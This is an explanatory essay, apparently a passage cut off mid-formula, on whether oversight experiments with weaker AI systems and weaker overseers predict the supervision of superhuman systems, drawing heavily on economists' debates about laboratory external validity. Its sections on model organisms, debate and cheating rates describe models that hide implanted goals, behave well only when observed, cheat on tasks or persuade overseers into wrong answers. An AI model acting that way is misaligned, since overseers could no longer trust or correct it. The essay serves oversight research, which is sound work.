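# When experiments on weaker AI systems predict how superhuman systems will behave

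## What is a weak analogue, and why do researchers rely on one?

A weak analogue is an experimental setup with weaker AI systems, or weaker overseers, that researchers use to learn about a target case they cannot study directly. The overseer is the person or model that judges, rewards or corrects a system's work. In the target case, people oversee a superhuman system, meaning one that outperforms the best human experts either in one domain (narrowly superhuman) or in nearly all of them (generally superhuman). Nobody has yet built a generally superhuman system, so researchers cannot test oversight methods on one. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) gives this as the reason for its experiments, in which small language models supervise larger ones.

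### Why the target case is hard to study

Developers steer today's models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more common. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, observe that this works well when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. They give the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. The reviewer's ratings would tend to reward code that looks right, even when it isn't.

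Scalable oversight methods are meant to let an overseer supervise a system more capable than itself. To test such a method, an experimenter has to compare the overseer's verdicts with the ground truth, meaning the correct answers, which the experimenter knows and the overseer doesn't. When the system is superhuman, the experimenter often doesn't know the correct answers either. For example, if no human can tell whether a program is safe, the experimenter can't measure how often the overseer judges such programs correctly. Burns and colleagues score their own experiments against correct answers, but they acknowledge that no such answers will exist for superhuman work that people cannot evaluate.

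By late 2026 the target case already existed in part. AI systems outperformed the best human experts in some domains, most visibly in mathematics, and people were still training, testing and correcting them. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models rival the best humans in domains where a program can easily check the work, but lag in fuzzier work such as creative writing or designing scientific experiments.

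Mathematics is comparatively easy to oversee. People may be able to check a proof that no living mathematician could find, and software can check a proof written in a formal language. Oversight is harder when a system is superhuman at work that nobody can check. Still, the people who supervise current systems already have a practical reason to ask whether a method that worked on last year's weaker models will work on this year's.

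### Four kinds of weak analogue

Researchers can use theory as well as experiments to predict how powerful AI systems will behave. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the best guesses about such systems as a mixture of extrapolation from current, more limited models and calculation of what an ideal or computationally limited strategist would do. The calculations depend on assumptions about the system's abilities and aims, which researchers have to test. But an experiment in which people supervise a model they fully understand leaves out the difficulty of supervising a system that is hard to understand. A weak analogue reproduces that difficulty by making the overseer weaker instead of making the system stronger. It uses stand-ins, which are parts of the experiment that take the place of parts of the target case.

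Sandwiching is named for the position of the model, whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who score the result at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people with no medical training trying to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. The non-experts stand in for the people who will one day oversee superhuman systems, and the model stands in for such a system. The experts supply the ground truth, but nobody will be able to fill their role when the system is superhuman, so Bowman and colleagues aim for a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, with no expert to catch their mistakes.

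Researchers create part of the gap between overseer and system in these experiments. Bowman and colleagues used the answer keys of two multiple-choice tests in place of experts. For one test, they gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They also dropped one participant from each group of five because that person, working alone, had outscored the model. Including such people would have undermined the premise that the overseer lacks something the model can provide. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to a more ordinary situation, in which users ask a model for software they can neither fully specify nor reliably check.

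A second approach uses a small model in place of the human overseer and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system. In weak-to-strong training, Burns and colleagues first train the small model on correct answers and then have it label new examples, some of which it gets wrong. They train the large model on those labels and compare it with a copy trained on the correct answers. Because no humans take part, researchers can repeat the experiment quickly with any pair of models and on almost any task. However, Burns and colleagues point out that a small model's errors may not resemble those a person would make.

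In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They intended the judge to be a human, but their first test used an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses weaker language models as the judges. The debaters stand in for superhuman systems, the judge stands in for a human, and a dataset's answer key gives the correct answers.

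Experimenters can make the judge weaker by hiding a text that the debaters have read, or by choosing a judge that reasons less well. Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap in reasoning matters more in the long run, since superhuman systems will probably exceed people in many abilities and not just in access to documents. A debater can make up for the hidden text by quoting it accurately, but it is much less clear what would make up for weaker reasoning.

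While these designs all reproduce an overseer who knows too little, model organisms reproduce a system with a hidden fault. The term comes from biology, where researchers study mice or fruit flies to learn about other species. In AI safety, it means a model that researchers have deliberately trained or prompted to have a flaw so that they can study it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, sketches one such experiment. Researchers instruct a model to pursue an unwanted goal, label each input as either training or real use, and then train the model to be helpful and harmless. They then check whether the unwanted goal returns when an input is labeled as real use.

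In this kind of experiment, a current model stands in for the superhuman system, and an implanted flaw stands in for one that might arise unintentionally. The researchers know what they implanted, and that knowledge serves as the ground truth. The argument for implanting a flaw, rather than waiting to come across a deceptive system, is that a system that deceived people well would also evade the methods for detecting deception.

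### The economists' version of the problem

Experimental economists had a similar problem decades earlier. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) used a series of games to test the theory of supply and demand. Laboratory work in economics grew rapidly from the mid-1980s. The typical experiment has students bargain or trade for small sums, but a policymaker wants to know about a real market, where professionals trade for large sums and no experimenter is watching.

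*On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2012) describes a talk from early in List's career about whether students collude in the laboratory and what this meant for officials trying to stop collusion. List asked whether traders in a market outside the laboratory would behave the same way. The others present dismissed the question as naive, but it later became one of the main disputes in the field.

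Three terms from that dispute are also useful for AI experiments. A treatment effect is the change in an outcome caused by changing one factor while the others stay fixed. *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences* (Falk and Heckman, 2009) gives the example of a game in which participants playing firms offer wages to participants playing workers. The workers then choose how much effort to give, knowing that effort costs them money and that nobody will punish them for doing the minimum. The treatment effect is the change in effort caused by a higher wage. Workers do give more effort when wages are higher, which purely selfish workers would not. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so experimenters commonly assign people to one or the other at random and compare the groups.

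Background conditions are all the other factors that affect the outcome. In the wage game, they include the number of firms, whether the players know each other's identities, whether they will meet again, and who the players are. Transfer means that a result found in one setting also holds in another. Economists call this external validity or generalizability. Transfer is qualitative if the direction of an effect carries over and quantitative if its size does too.

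The same terms apply to a debate experiment. An experimenter might compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. The treatment effect is the change in how often the judge is right. The background conditions include the judge's ability, the subject matter and whether the judge can read the source text. The question of transfer is whether debate would still help if the judge were a person and the debaters were superhuman.

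Some sciences hardly need to worry about this. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, note that astronomers can identify gases in a distant galaxy from measurements of its light, because the same physical laws seem to hold everywhere. People are less obliging. Levitt and List name five influences on behaviour, besides the money at stake in a choice, that can differ between laboratory and market:

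- moral considerations
- scrutiny by others
- the context of the decision
- which people choose to take part
- the size of the stakes

An AI system is more like the people than the gas in this respect. Its behaviour depends on its training and on the situation described to it, and it may respond to signs that the situation is a test.

### Three claims an experiment might support

Researchers may use an experiment on a weak analogue to try to show that a certain failure can happen, that one oversight method works better than another, or that a failure will happen at a certain rate. Each conclusion requires a different degree of similarity to the target case, so evidence that is good enough for one can be nearly worthless for another.

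One clear instance is enough to show that a failure can happen, even in a quite artificial setting. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes a scale of realism whose lowest step is a model that misbehaves only because researchers explicitly trained or prompted it to. Even such a model shows that models of its kind are capable of the behaviour. Applying the conclusion to a superhuman system also requires assuming that greater ability would not remove the failure. That assumption is doubtful for mistakes that come from incompetence, such as losing track of a long document, but much safer for failures that take skill, such as behaving well only under observation. If researchers cannot make a small model fail in some way, that is weak evidence that a stronger one would not, because the small model may just lack an ability that the stronger one would have.

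A claim that one method beats another concerns the direction of a treatment effect, so it needs only qualitative transfer. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that most laboratory work in economics aims only for this kind of transfer. One of their examples concerns the winner's curse, the tendency for the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the item's value. In experiments with students, public information about the item's value lowered the seller's revenue because it reduced overbidding. Kessler and Vesterlund expect the size of this effect to differ for oil company executives, but not its direction.

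The experiment can therefore differ from the target case in many ways, as long as none of the differences reverses the ranking. Researchers can't take that for granted in AI oversight. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved on consultancy for three of their five pairings of models and made no difference for the other two, so a ranking may depend on which model judges which.

Frequency is the hardest of the three to establish. When researchers compare two methods, they measure the difference between two failure rates, so some of the experiment's peculiarities may cancel out, which can't happen with a single rate. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* therefore treats only its most realistic settings as evidence about likelihood. In these settings, the failure appears even though the developers are actively trying to prevent it.

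Even an experiment with a realistic model and realistic training doesn't show how often the model will have an opportunity to fail in real use. Suppose researchers write a hundred test tasks, each with an easy opportunity to cheat, and the model cheats on twenty. If one real task in 1,000 offers such an opportunity, and the model takes it at the same rate, it will cheat on about one real task in 5,000. A superhuman system might also find opportunities in tasks where the researchers saw none, which would make the estimate of one in 1,000 too low.

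## When does a laboratory result hold elsewhere?

In experimental economics, parallelism is the principle that what experimenters have established about people and markets in the laboratory also holds elsewhere, as long as the other relevant conditions are similar. Smith (1980) used the term in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, adapting the idea from the astronomer Harlow Shapley, who had applied it to physical laws.

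In economics, whether a laboratory result holds elsewhere depends largely on whether the other relevant conditions are similar. Smith thought that only evidence could settle whether a regularity in behaviour persists in a different environment. A theory leaves out most of what makes a real market complicated, so anyone who applies it assumes that the omitted details don't matter. If behaviour differs between two environments, some of those details do matter, and economists have to extend the theory to include them.

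Critics often call experiments unrealistic, and Smith had two replies. First, he asked whether the missing feature was part of the theory being tested. The traders' occupation is not part of the theory of supply and demand, so a critic who objects that the traders were students is objecting to the theory as much as to the experiment. Second, he asked for field data showing that people behave differently outside the laboratory. Without such data, he considered the criticism pure speculation. This second reply is much weaker when the target case is oversight of a generally superhuman system, because neither the critic nor the experimenter has data from that case.

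### A general theory has to work in simple cases

In a typical laboratory market, people trade an abstract good, and the experimenter promises each buyer a sum of money for every unit they buy. A buyer promised $3 for a unit who pays $2.50 keeps 50 cents. Smith compares the good to a share in a company, which also has value only because its owner can claim money for it. According to Kessler and Vesterlund, Plott argued in *Industrial Organization Theory and Experimental Economics* that these are real markets, so the general principles of economics should hold in them. Plott (2001) repeats the point in *Equilibrium, Equilibration, Information and Multiple Markets*, saying that the markets are simple but real people make real decisions in them for real money. A model that economists apply to complicated markets ought to work in simple ones.

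This argument gives experimenters a way to show that a theory is wrong. Economists have long explained how markets reach the right prices by imagining an auctioneer who announces prices, asks everyone how much they would trade, and adjusts the prices until supply equals demand. Only then does anyone trade. Plott reports that experimenters tried this procedure many times with several goods at once, and that in many of these experiments nobody traded at all. Participants weren't bound by their answers, so they answered strategically. Because the procedure often failed with a few people and a few goods, it is unlikely to explain how real markets reach their prices.

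Success in the laboratory is weaker evidence. Plott acknowledges that people who apply a theory in the field trust it further than the evidence justifies, because the field always contains features that nobody has tested.

Plott's *Dimensions of Parallelism* (1986) describes how the asymmetry works in a policy dispute. American railroad companies wanted the government to make barge companies publish their rates, and argued that this would make the industry more competitive. A sceptical official commissioned an experiment. If published rates failed to increase competition in a laboratory market, the railroads would have to explain why a theory meant for a complicated industry failed in a simple one. The experimenters copied the relative sizes of the firms and other features of the barge trade, because the railroads could have used any difference between the laboratory and the industry to explain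 away an unwelcome result. They could not remove every difference, and Plott notes that there are infinitely many possible explanations of this kind.

The same test applies to claims about AI oversight. Suppose someone claims that debate helps every judge who is less capable than the debaters. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit over consultancy in two of their five pairings of models, so the defender of this claim has to explain what was special about those two. The defender could instead claim only that debate helps human judges of superhuman debaters, which no experiment on small models can refute. But then the three pairings in which debate helped don't support the claim either, unless the defender can say what they have in common with humans judging superhuman debaters.

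### The all-causes model

Another of Plott's cases shows what an inference from laboratory to field requires. A flying club had to choose a fleet of aircraft. One member designed the voting agenda to lead the club to the fleet that member preferred, and the club chose it. To test whether the agenda had caused the choice, Plott and his co-author Levine recreated the vote in a laboratory. They replaced the aircraft with letters of the alphabet and used payments to give participants preferences close to those club members had reported in a questionnaire. When they changed the agenda but kept the payments the same, the groups made different decisions.

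To conclude that the agenda had also influenced the club's decision, Plott had to assume that the members' preferences were close to those in the experiment, and that preferences led to votes in the same way in both settings. He could examine the first assumption by running more experiments with different preferences. The second is a theory of behaviour, and he thought that how far to trust it was a matter of judgement.

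The model that Falk and Heckman use to analyse transfer makes both assumptions explicit. Economists call it the all-causes model, because it includes everything that affects the outcome:

Y = f(X, Z)

Y is the outcome, X is the factor that the experimenter varies, and Z is the complete list of background conditions. The function f describes how causes produce the outcome. If the experimenter changes X from x₀ to x₁, the treatment effect is

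f(x₁, Z) − f(x₀, Z)

For the flying club, X is the agenda, and Z includes the members' preferences. Plott's first assumption was that Z was similar in the laboratory and the club, and his second was that f was the same in both. In the comparison of debate with consultancy, X is which of the two is used, and Y is the judge's accuracy.

The formula for the treatment effect contains Z, the background conditions. An experiment therefore measures the effect of debate under one set of conditions, and the effect may be different under another.

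### When the size of an effect carries over

Falk and Heckman ask what would have to be true for an experiment to reveal an effect that is the same everywhere. Their first condition is that f is separable in X, meaning that X and Z make separate contributions that add together:

f(X, Z) = φ(X) + g(Z)

The treatment effect is then

[φ(x₁) + g(Z)] − [φ(x₀) + g(Z)] = φ(x₁) − φ(x₀)

The background term g(Z) cancels, so background conditions can make the outcome better or worse but cannot change the size of the treatment's effect. For example, if debate adds 6 points to a weak judge's accuracy, it also adds 6 points to a strong judge's.

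Their second condition is that Y is linear in X, so that φ(X) = bX for some constant b. The effect is then b(x₁ − x₀), which depends only on the size of the change. Suppose X is the number of rounds in a debate. An experiment that compares two rounds with three also predicts the benefit of going from nine to ten if every round adds 2 points, but not if the first few rounds supply nearly all the benefit.

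When X has only two values, such as consultancy and debate, only one change is possible, so linearity holds automatically. Whether the result holds elsewhere then depends on separability alone, which can't be exactly true for accuracy scores. A method that raises one judge's score from 60% to 72% can't add 12 points for a judge who already scores 95%. At best, the effect is roughly constant over some range of judges.

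Falk and Heckman point out that these conditions apply to field experiments as much as to laboratory ones. If f is separable and linear, either kind of experiment will find the universal effect. If it isn't, a study of students and a study of sports-card traders each measure the effect under their own conditions, and neither is automatically the better guide to a third group. Falk and Heckman conclude that applying a finding to a new setting "requires a model" unless the experiment reproduces the exact question and population of interest.

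The conditions are stricter than a researcher needs to predict the effect of debate in one particular setting. For that, it is enough that the differences between the setting and the experiment don't change the effect. A researcher might be able to argue for this even when other differences would change it a great deal.

### When only the direction has to carry over

Kessler and Vesterlund explain why laboratory economists mostly expect only the direction of an effect to hold outside the laboratory. Every model leaves out factors that its author considers minor, and those factors can easily change the size of an effect. They mention a fundraising experiment in which a charity announced how much of its target it had already raised. When this figure went from 10% to 67%, contributions rose nearly sixfold. Few people would expect a sixfold increase in every other campaign, but they might well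 expect some increase. The economists who tested designs for the US government's auctions of radio spectrum were also looking for general principles of bidding rather than trying to forecast revenue.

Kessler and Vesterlund require only two conditions for the direction of an effect to carry over. Y must be monotonic in X, and no change in Z can reverse the effect. Monotonic means that increasing X always moves Y in the same direction, though not necessarily at a steady rate. Monotonicity matters when the target uses different values of X from the experiment. For example, extra rounds of debate might help a judge up to a point and then confuse the judge. An experiment with short debates would then give the wrong direction for very long ones.

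When the background Z differs between the experiment and the target, the direction of the result carries over only if f(x₁, Z) − f(x₀, Z) keeps the same sign for every Z that separates them, though its size may vary widely. If X has only two values, such as consultancy and debate, this condition on Z is the only one needed to predict the direction.

The requirement that an effect have the same direction in the laboratory and elsewhere is much weaker than separability, but it can still fail. In the auction experiments on the winner's curse, public information lowered the seller's revenue by correcting bidders who had overlooked the curse. If all the bidders already allowed for the curse, they would bid low as a precaution. Public information would then give them less reason for caution, so it may well raise their bids and the seller's revenue. The direction of the effect would therefore depend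 on how sophisticated the bidders are. A similar reversal is a serious possibility in AI oversight, where the experiment and the target differ most in the participants' ability.

### How far from the experiment can a result reach?

The conditions so far treat transfer as something that either holds or fails. Al-Ubaydli and List also consider how far the new case is from the ones tested. They describe generalizing as changing one's belief about a case outside the data. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether raising sales tax from 10% to 15% would increase revenue in a city with a mean income of $30,000. She can experiment only in two cities with a mean income of $20,000 and two with $35,000. She raises the tax in one randomly chosen city from each pair. Revenue goes up in both pairs, and she revises her probability of an increase in the $30,000 city from 0.5 to 0.6.

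Results have zero generalizability if they don't change the researcher's beliefs about anything outside the experiment. They have local generalizability if they change beliefs about settings very similar to those tested, such as a city with a mean income of $35,100. They have global generalizability if they also change beliefs about more distant settings, as they did for the researcher with the $30,000 city. She had data on both sides of her target, but someone extrapolating to a superhuman system has data on only one side.

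Local generalizability requires little more than continuity, which means that the treatment effect has no sudden jumps as background conditions change. If the effect is continuous, a researcher can keep it as close as she likes to the measured value by keeping conditions close enough to those she tested. But she can't work out from continuity alone how close they must be. A continuous effect can be +4 where she measured it and −40 a short distance away. To predict the effect further from the tested conditions, she must also assume a limit on how quickly it can change.

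Al-Ubaydli and List use these distinctions to compare laboratory and field evidence. They assume that economists care mainly about natural settings, those that could plausibly exist without a researcher, and put forward three propositions. If results generalize globally, neither kind of experiment is demonstrably better. If results generalize only locally, field experiments are more useful, because their results extend to similar natural settings, while laboratory results extend only to other artificial ones. If results don't generalize at all, field experiments are still more useful, because each at least describes one natural setting.

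Whether a laboratory result holds elsewhere probably depends on the experiment. Results should hold best when moral concerns are absent, the calculations are easy, and participants either don't need experience or gain it quickly. It also helps if the result doesn't depend on who chooses to take part, and if the laboratory copies the important features of the real problem. Experiments on how markets reach their prices come close to meeting these conditions, and they have done well in comparisons with a real market.

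The second proposition is also a reply to Falk and Heckman. According to Al-Ubaydli and List, separability is necessary only for global generalization, and continuity is enough for a field experimenter who wants to generalize to nearby markets. This is right, but it doesn't help anyone whose target is far from both the laboratory and the field experiment, which was the situation Falk and Heckman had in mind.

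*Two strands of field experiments in economics* (Nagatsu and Favereau, 2019) distinguishes the worry that an experiment is artificial from the worry that its result might not generalize. Economists often treat the two as a single problem, which they call external validity. Moving an experiment into a real market addresses the first worry but leaves much of the second.

A company could run a field experiment on the people who supervise its current AI systems in ordinary use. For next month's slightly better system, this would probably be the best evidence available. For a system far more capable than any expert, though, it may be nearly as poor a guide as a laboratory study, because the large difference is in capability, which a realistic setting does not change. Al-Ubaydli and List accept that field experiments cannot answer some questions. Nobody can randomly vary a country's interest rate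 to see what happens to inflation, but an experimenter can do so in a small model economy. They therefore regard field and laboratory experiments as complements.

### A method that helps in every test and then does harm

Local and global generalization can differ greatly, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers test an oversight method with pairs of models. The overseer answers a set of questions with and without the method, and the researchers score both attempts against an answer key. They repeat the test at three capability gaps, measured on an agreed scale.

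| Capability gap | Effect on the overseer's accuracy | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12 points | measured |
| 2 | +8 points | measured |
| 3 | +4 points | measured |
| 4 | 0 points | trend continued |
| 5 | −4 points | trend continued |

The method helped every time, by an average of 8 points, and every measurement was correct. The three results lie on the line

effect = 16 − 4 × gap

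If the line continues, the method makes no difference at a gap of 4 and does harm at a gap of 5, so even the direction of its effect fails to transfer. Such a reversal is plausible because a method that lets the system explain its answers also lets it persuade. A slightly stronger system may mostly inform the overseer, while a much stronger one may be able to talk the overseer into accepting wrong answers.

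In the all-causes model, the capability gap is part of Z. The measured effects differ between gaps, so the condition for quantitative transfer fails even within the experiment. The condition for qualitative transfer holds at all three tested gaps and fails only outside them. Testing only one gap, or reporting only the average across the three, would have hidden the variation that gave warning of this failure.

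The straight line is also an assumption. The measurements are compatible with a benefit that levels off at 3 points, or one that collapses just beyond a gap of 3. Suppose the researchers had good reason to believe that the effect never changes by more than 4 points per unit of gap. Since the effect is +4 at a gap of 3, it would lie between 0 and +8 at a gap of 4, so the method would at least do no harm. At a gap of 5, it would lie between −4 and +12, so the method could help or harm. The data cannot establish this limit either, because they only show how fast the effect changes between gaps of 1 and 3.

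### Reweighting results for a different mix of conditions

Sometimes the target contains the same conditions as the experiment but in different proportions. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when and how researchers can correct for this. They complain that most writing on the subject lists threats, meaning reasons why a result might not carry over, and less often states the assumptions under which it does. Levitt and List's five influences on behaviour are a list of threats. Pearl and Bareinboim think researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because an explicit assumption invites criticism.

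Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. The researchers want to know the average effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can keep the Los Angeles effect for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population. In general,

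target effect = sum over z of (effect at z) × (share of z in the target)

Here z stands for one background condition, such as an age group, and the shares add up to 1.

The same correction can be applied to oversight. Suppose a method raises an overseer's accuracy by 10 points on easy tasks and lowers it by 5 points on hard ones. If 80% of the tasks in the experiment are easy, the average effect is

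0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 8 − 1 = +7 points

In real use, perhaps only 20% of the tasks are easy. The average there is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = 2 − 4 = −2 points

The effects on easy and hard tasks are the same in both calculations, but the change in the mix of tasks makes the method harmful instead of helpful. The two effects cancel out when a third of the tasks are easy, so a developer considering the method needs to know whether more or less than a third of the real workload is easy. Readers could not calculate that threshold from a report that gave only the average of +7.

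Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, trace most concerns about external validity to effects that differ between people or settings, a concern that applies here too. Besides reweighting, they recommend repeating an experiment in different settings. They cite seven randomised experiments on microfinance (small loans to poor people) that had remarkably consistent results. Such agreement makes it more plausible that the differences between the settings don't matter, though they warn that nothing can guarantee external validity.

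Which settings researchers choose matters more than how many. Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, study a programme that helps migrant workers in South Asia send money home through mobile banking. Governments or charities could offer it along hundreds of migration routes, but researchers can afford experiments on only a few. Gechter and colleagues use data from an earlier trial in Bangladesh to calculate which routes researchers should test to learn the most about the others. The routes they select tend to be fairly typical ones, where it is uncertain whether the programme would work. Experimenting where the programme looks most promising, and then assuming it works equally well everywhere, can leave people worse off than running no new experiment.

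Oversight researchers are similarly tempted to demonstrate a method on the pair of models or the set of tasks where it works best. However, they cannot simply follow the advice to choose typical cases, because a superhuman system would be more capable than any they can test, whereas the migration routes that matter surround the ones in the experiment. The most informative experiments may therefore be those with the most capable systems and the widest capability gaps at which researchers can still score the results.

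### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that the effect at each z is the same in the experiment and in the target. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail when z is only a proxy for the variable that changes the effect. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill has no influence on how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the skill when they are younger, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the average effect is the same in both, so reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If the difference in skill comes from a difference in age, an adjustment may be necessary. The researchers cannot tell which is true from data on skill alone, so they have to know something about what causes the difference.

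Task length could mislead oversight researchers in the same way. Suppose the long tasks in an experiment are mostly difficult, and the method does harm on them. In real use, long tasks might be mostly routine, and the method would help with them. Researchers who reweighted the experimental results by task length would then predict harm where there was none.

The simple formula also fails if the treatment changes z. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a drug that affects heart disease partly by changing a patient's cholesterol. In the oversight case, z might be the overseer's confidence after hearing the arguments, which debate can raise or lower. Researchers then can't use one fixed set of shares. They have to predict the outcome separately with and without debate, using the levels of confidence each condition would produce in the target, and take the difference.

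To keep track of such assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a causal diagram and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming it is the same in both. Someone who marks every mechanism has no grounds for assuming that the populations share anything, and so can't use results from one to learn about the other.

### Conditions that nobody has sampled

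Reweighting can change the proportions of the conditions in an experiment, but it can't supply a condition that was missing. Suppose that half the tasks in real use are easy, 30% are hard, and the remaining 20% are of a kind that the experiment never included. Using the effects from before, and writing e for the unknown effect on the new tasks, the formula gives

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.2 × e = 3.5 + 0.2e

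If e is below −17.5, the method does harm overall, and the experiment doesn't rule that out. Accuracy can't change by more than 100 points in either direction, so the overall effect must lie between −16.5 and +23.5, which is too wide a range to be useful.

The problem is worse with a superhuman system, because its capability is a background condition of every task it performs. A weaker system performed the easy tasks in the experiment, whereas a superhuman one performs all the tasks in the target, easy and hard. If z includes the system's capability, as it should when capability changes the effect, no experiment has sampled any of the target's conditions. Every term in the sum is then unknown, and the formula gives no estimate.

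Researchers can get an answer only by assuming that the effect depends on something they have sampled. They might assume, for example, that it depends on the gap in capability between overseer and system, not on how capable either is. A small model overseeing a medium-sized one would then be informative about a person overseeing a superhuman system, provided the gap was the same. Falk and Heckman say that transfer requires this kind of model of what the effect depends on, and much of the case for using weak analogues depends on this assumption. Researchers can check part of it now by holding the gap fixed and making both AI models stronger. If the effect changes, the assumption is false. If it stays the same, the result supports the assumption up to the strongest pair tested, but a direct check beyond that pair would need the system that the experiment was meant to replace.

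## How well have economists' experiments predicted real markets?

Economists' experiments have predicted some markets well but got the direction of an effect wrong in others. Their best record is on one of economics' oldest questions, whether trading brings prices to the level where supply equals demand.

Smith tested this in 1962 with double auctions, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and anyone can accept at any time. He assigned each buyer a value and each seller a cost, so he could calculate the competitive price and quantity in advance. Suppose four buyers value a unit at $10, $8, $6 and $4, and four sellers have costs of $3, $5, $7 and $9. At any price between $6 and $7, two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell, so the theory predicts two trades at a price in that range. Smith's traders didn't know each other's values or costs, yet within a few trading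 periods prices and quantities came close to the prediction.

In 2004 List ran the test in actual marketplaces, where people who traded sports cards and collector pins bargained face to face. After a few periods, prices again tended towards the competitive level. This extends Smith's result to experienced traders and to a looser way of trading. It doesn't show that the ordinary trade in cards and pins is competitive, because List, like Smith, assigned the values and costs. List (2026) explains in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* that assigning them helps economists test a theory, because in an ordinary market nobody can see what each buyer is willing to pay. If prices there miss the predicted level, an economist can't tell whether the theory of behaviour is wrong or only the assumptions about what buyers and sellers want.

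### Test beds for the spectrum auctions

In the 1990s the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning radio licences. It had many to sell at once, and a licence for one city could be worth more to a phone company that also held the licence for a neighbouring city. Theory gave only limited guidance on how to sell such goods, so Plott and other experimenters built test beds, small versions of a proposed auction in which paid participants bid under the actual rules.

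Designers can use a test bed to check whether a procedure works at all, by seeing whether the bidding ends, whether participants understand the rules, and whether anyone finds a way to exploit them. They can also compare how well two designs get licences to the bidders who value them most, because the experimenter has assigned the values. The experimenters weren't trying to forecast revenue.

The FCC held its first auctions in 1994, using a format in which bidding stays open on all the licences until nobody wants to raise a bid on any of them. The auctions ran to completion and raised billions of dollars, and governments in many other countries adopted the format, so the trials seem to have correctly predicted that it would work. It is harder to say whether they ranked the rival designs correctly, because the FCC never sold the same licences under two sets of rules. A trial of bidding rules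 also can't reveal problems that arise after the bidding. In 1996, for example, the FCC let smaller firms pay in instalments, and several of the largest winners went bankrupt before paying in full.

The economist Schram, quoted by Kessler and Vesterlund, compares laboratory experiments to wind tunnels. If a new aircraft survives initial wind tunnel tests, engineers test it in the tunnel under extreme conditions, then fly it without passengers before they let anyone travel in it. An oversight method could go through similar stages. Early trials with weak models would be most useful for finding faults in the procedure, since a stronger debater could probably exploit any loophole that a weak one can.

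### The Dutch auction reversal

In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until someone buys. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that amount. Vickrey showed in 1961 that bidders face the same decision in both. A Dutch bidder decides how far to let the price fall and, while waiting, learns only that nobody has bought yet. A sealed bid only matters if nobody else has bid more. A bidder should therefore choose the same price in either auction, and the seller should earn the same revenue.

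In a 1982 laboratory experiment, Cox, Roberson and Smith found that Dutch auctions raised 3–5% less than sealed-bid auctions. In a field study published in 1999, Lucking-Reiley sold collectible cards for the game Magic over the internet, and the Dutch auctions raised about 30% more than the sealed-bid ones. He took the conflicting results as a reason to doubt that people behave the same way in a laboratory as they do outside it.

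Katok and Kwasnica (2008), in *Time is money*, tested whether another difference between the two studies mattered, the speed at which the price fell. The laboratory clocks had dropped by between 0.75% and 2% of their maximum value every second, whereas the internet price dropped by about 5% a day. In their laboratory experiment, three people at a time bid for an artificial good, whose value to each bidder was drawn at random from between 1 and 100 tokens. In the Dutch auctions, the price started at 100 tokens and fell by 5 every 1, 10 or 30 seconds. Each version had 36 participants, who each took part in 21 auctions.

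| Auction | Average revenue (tokens) | Difference from sealed bids |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, price falls every second | 58.9 | −6.0 |
| Dutch, price falls every 10 seconds | 62.9 | −2.0 |
| Dutch, price falls every 30 seconds | 66.6 | +1.7 |
| Sealed bids | 64.9 | – |

Dutch auctions earned less than sealed bids with the faster clocks, as in the 1982 experiments, and more with the slowest clock, as on the internet. The evidence that speed matters is strong, since every group with the slowest clock produced more revenue than every group with the fastest. The evidence that Dutch auctions with the slowest clock earned more than sealed bids is weaker, since a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in fifteen if the two formats earned the same.

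Slow reactions don't explain the low revenue on the fast clock. If bidders had been stopping the clock later than they intended, they should have learned to stop it sooner, but the shortfall was not significantly smaller in the last ten rounds than in the first ten. Revenue was also low on the 10-second clock, where nobody had to react quickly.

Katok and Kwasnica suggest instead that bidders both enjoy the suspense of waiting and dislike the time it takes. Under simple assumptions about values and attitudes to risk, someone who values the good at v and competes in a group of N bidders should make a sealed bid of

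b = v × (N − 1) / N

In the Dutch auction, the same person should stop the clock at

b = v × (N − 1) / (N + a − cd)

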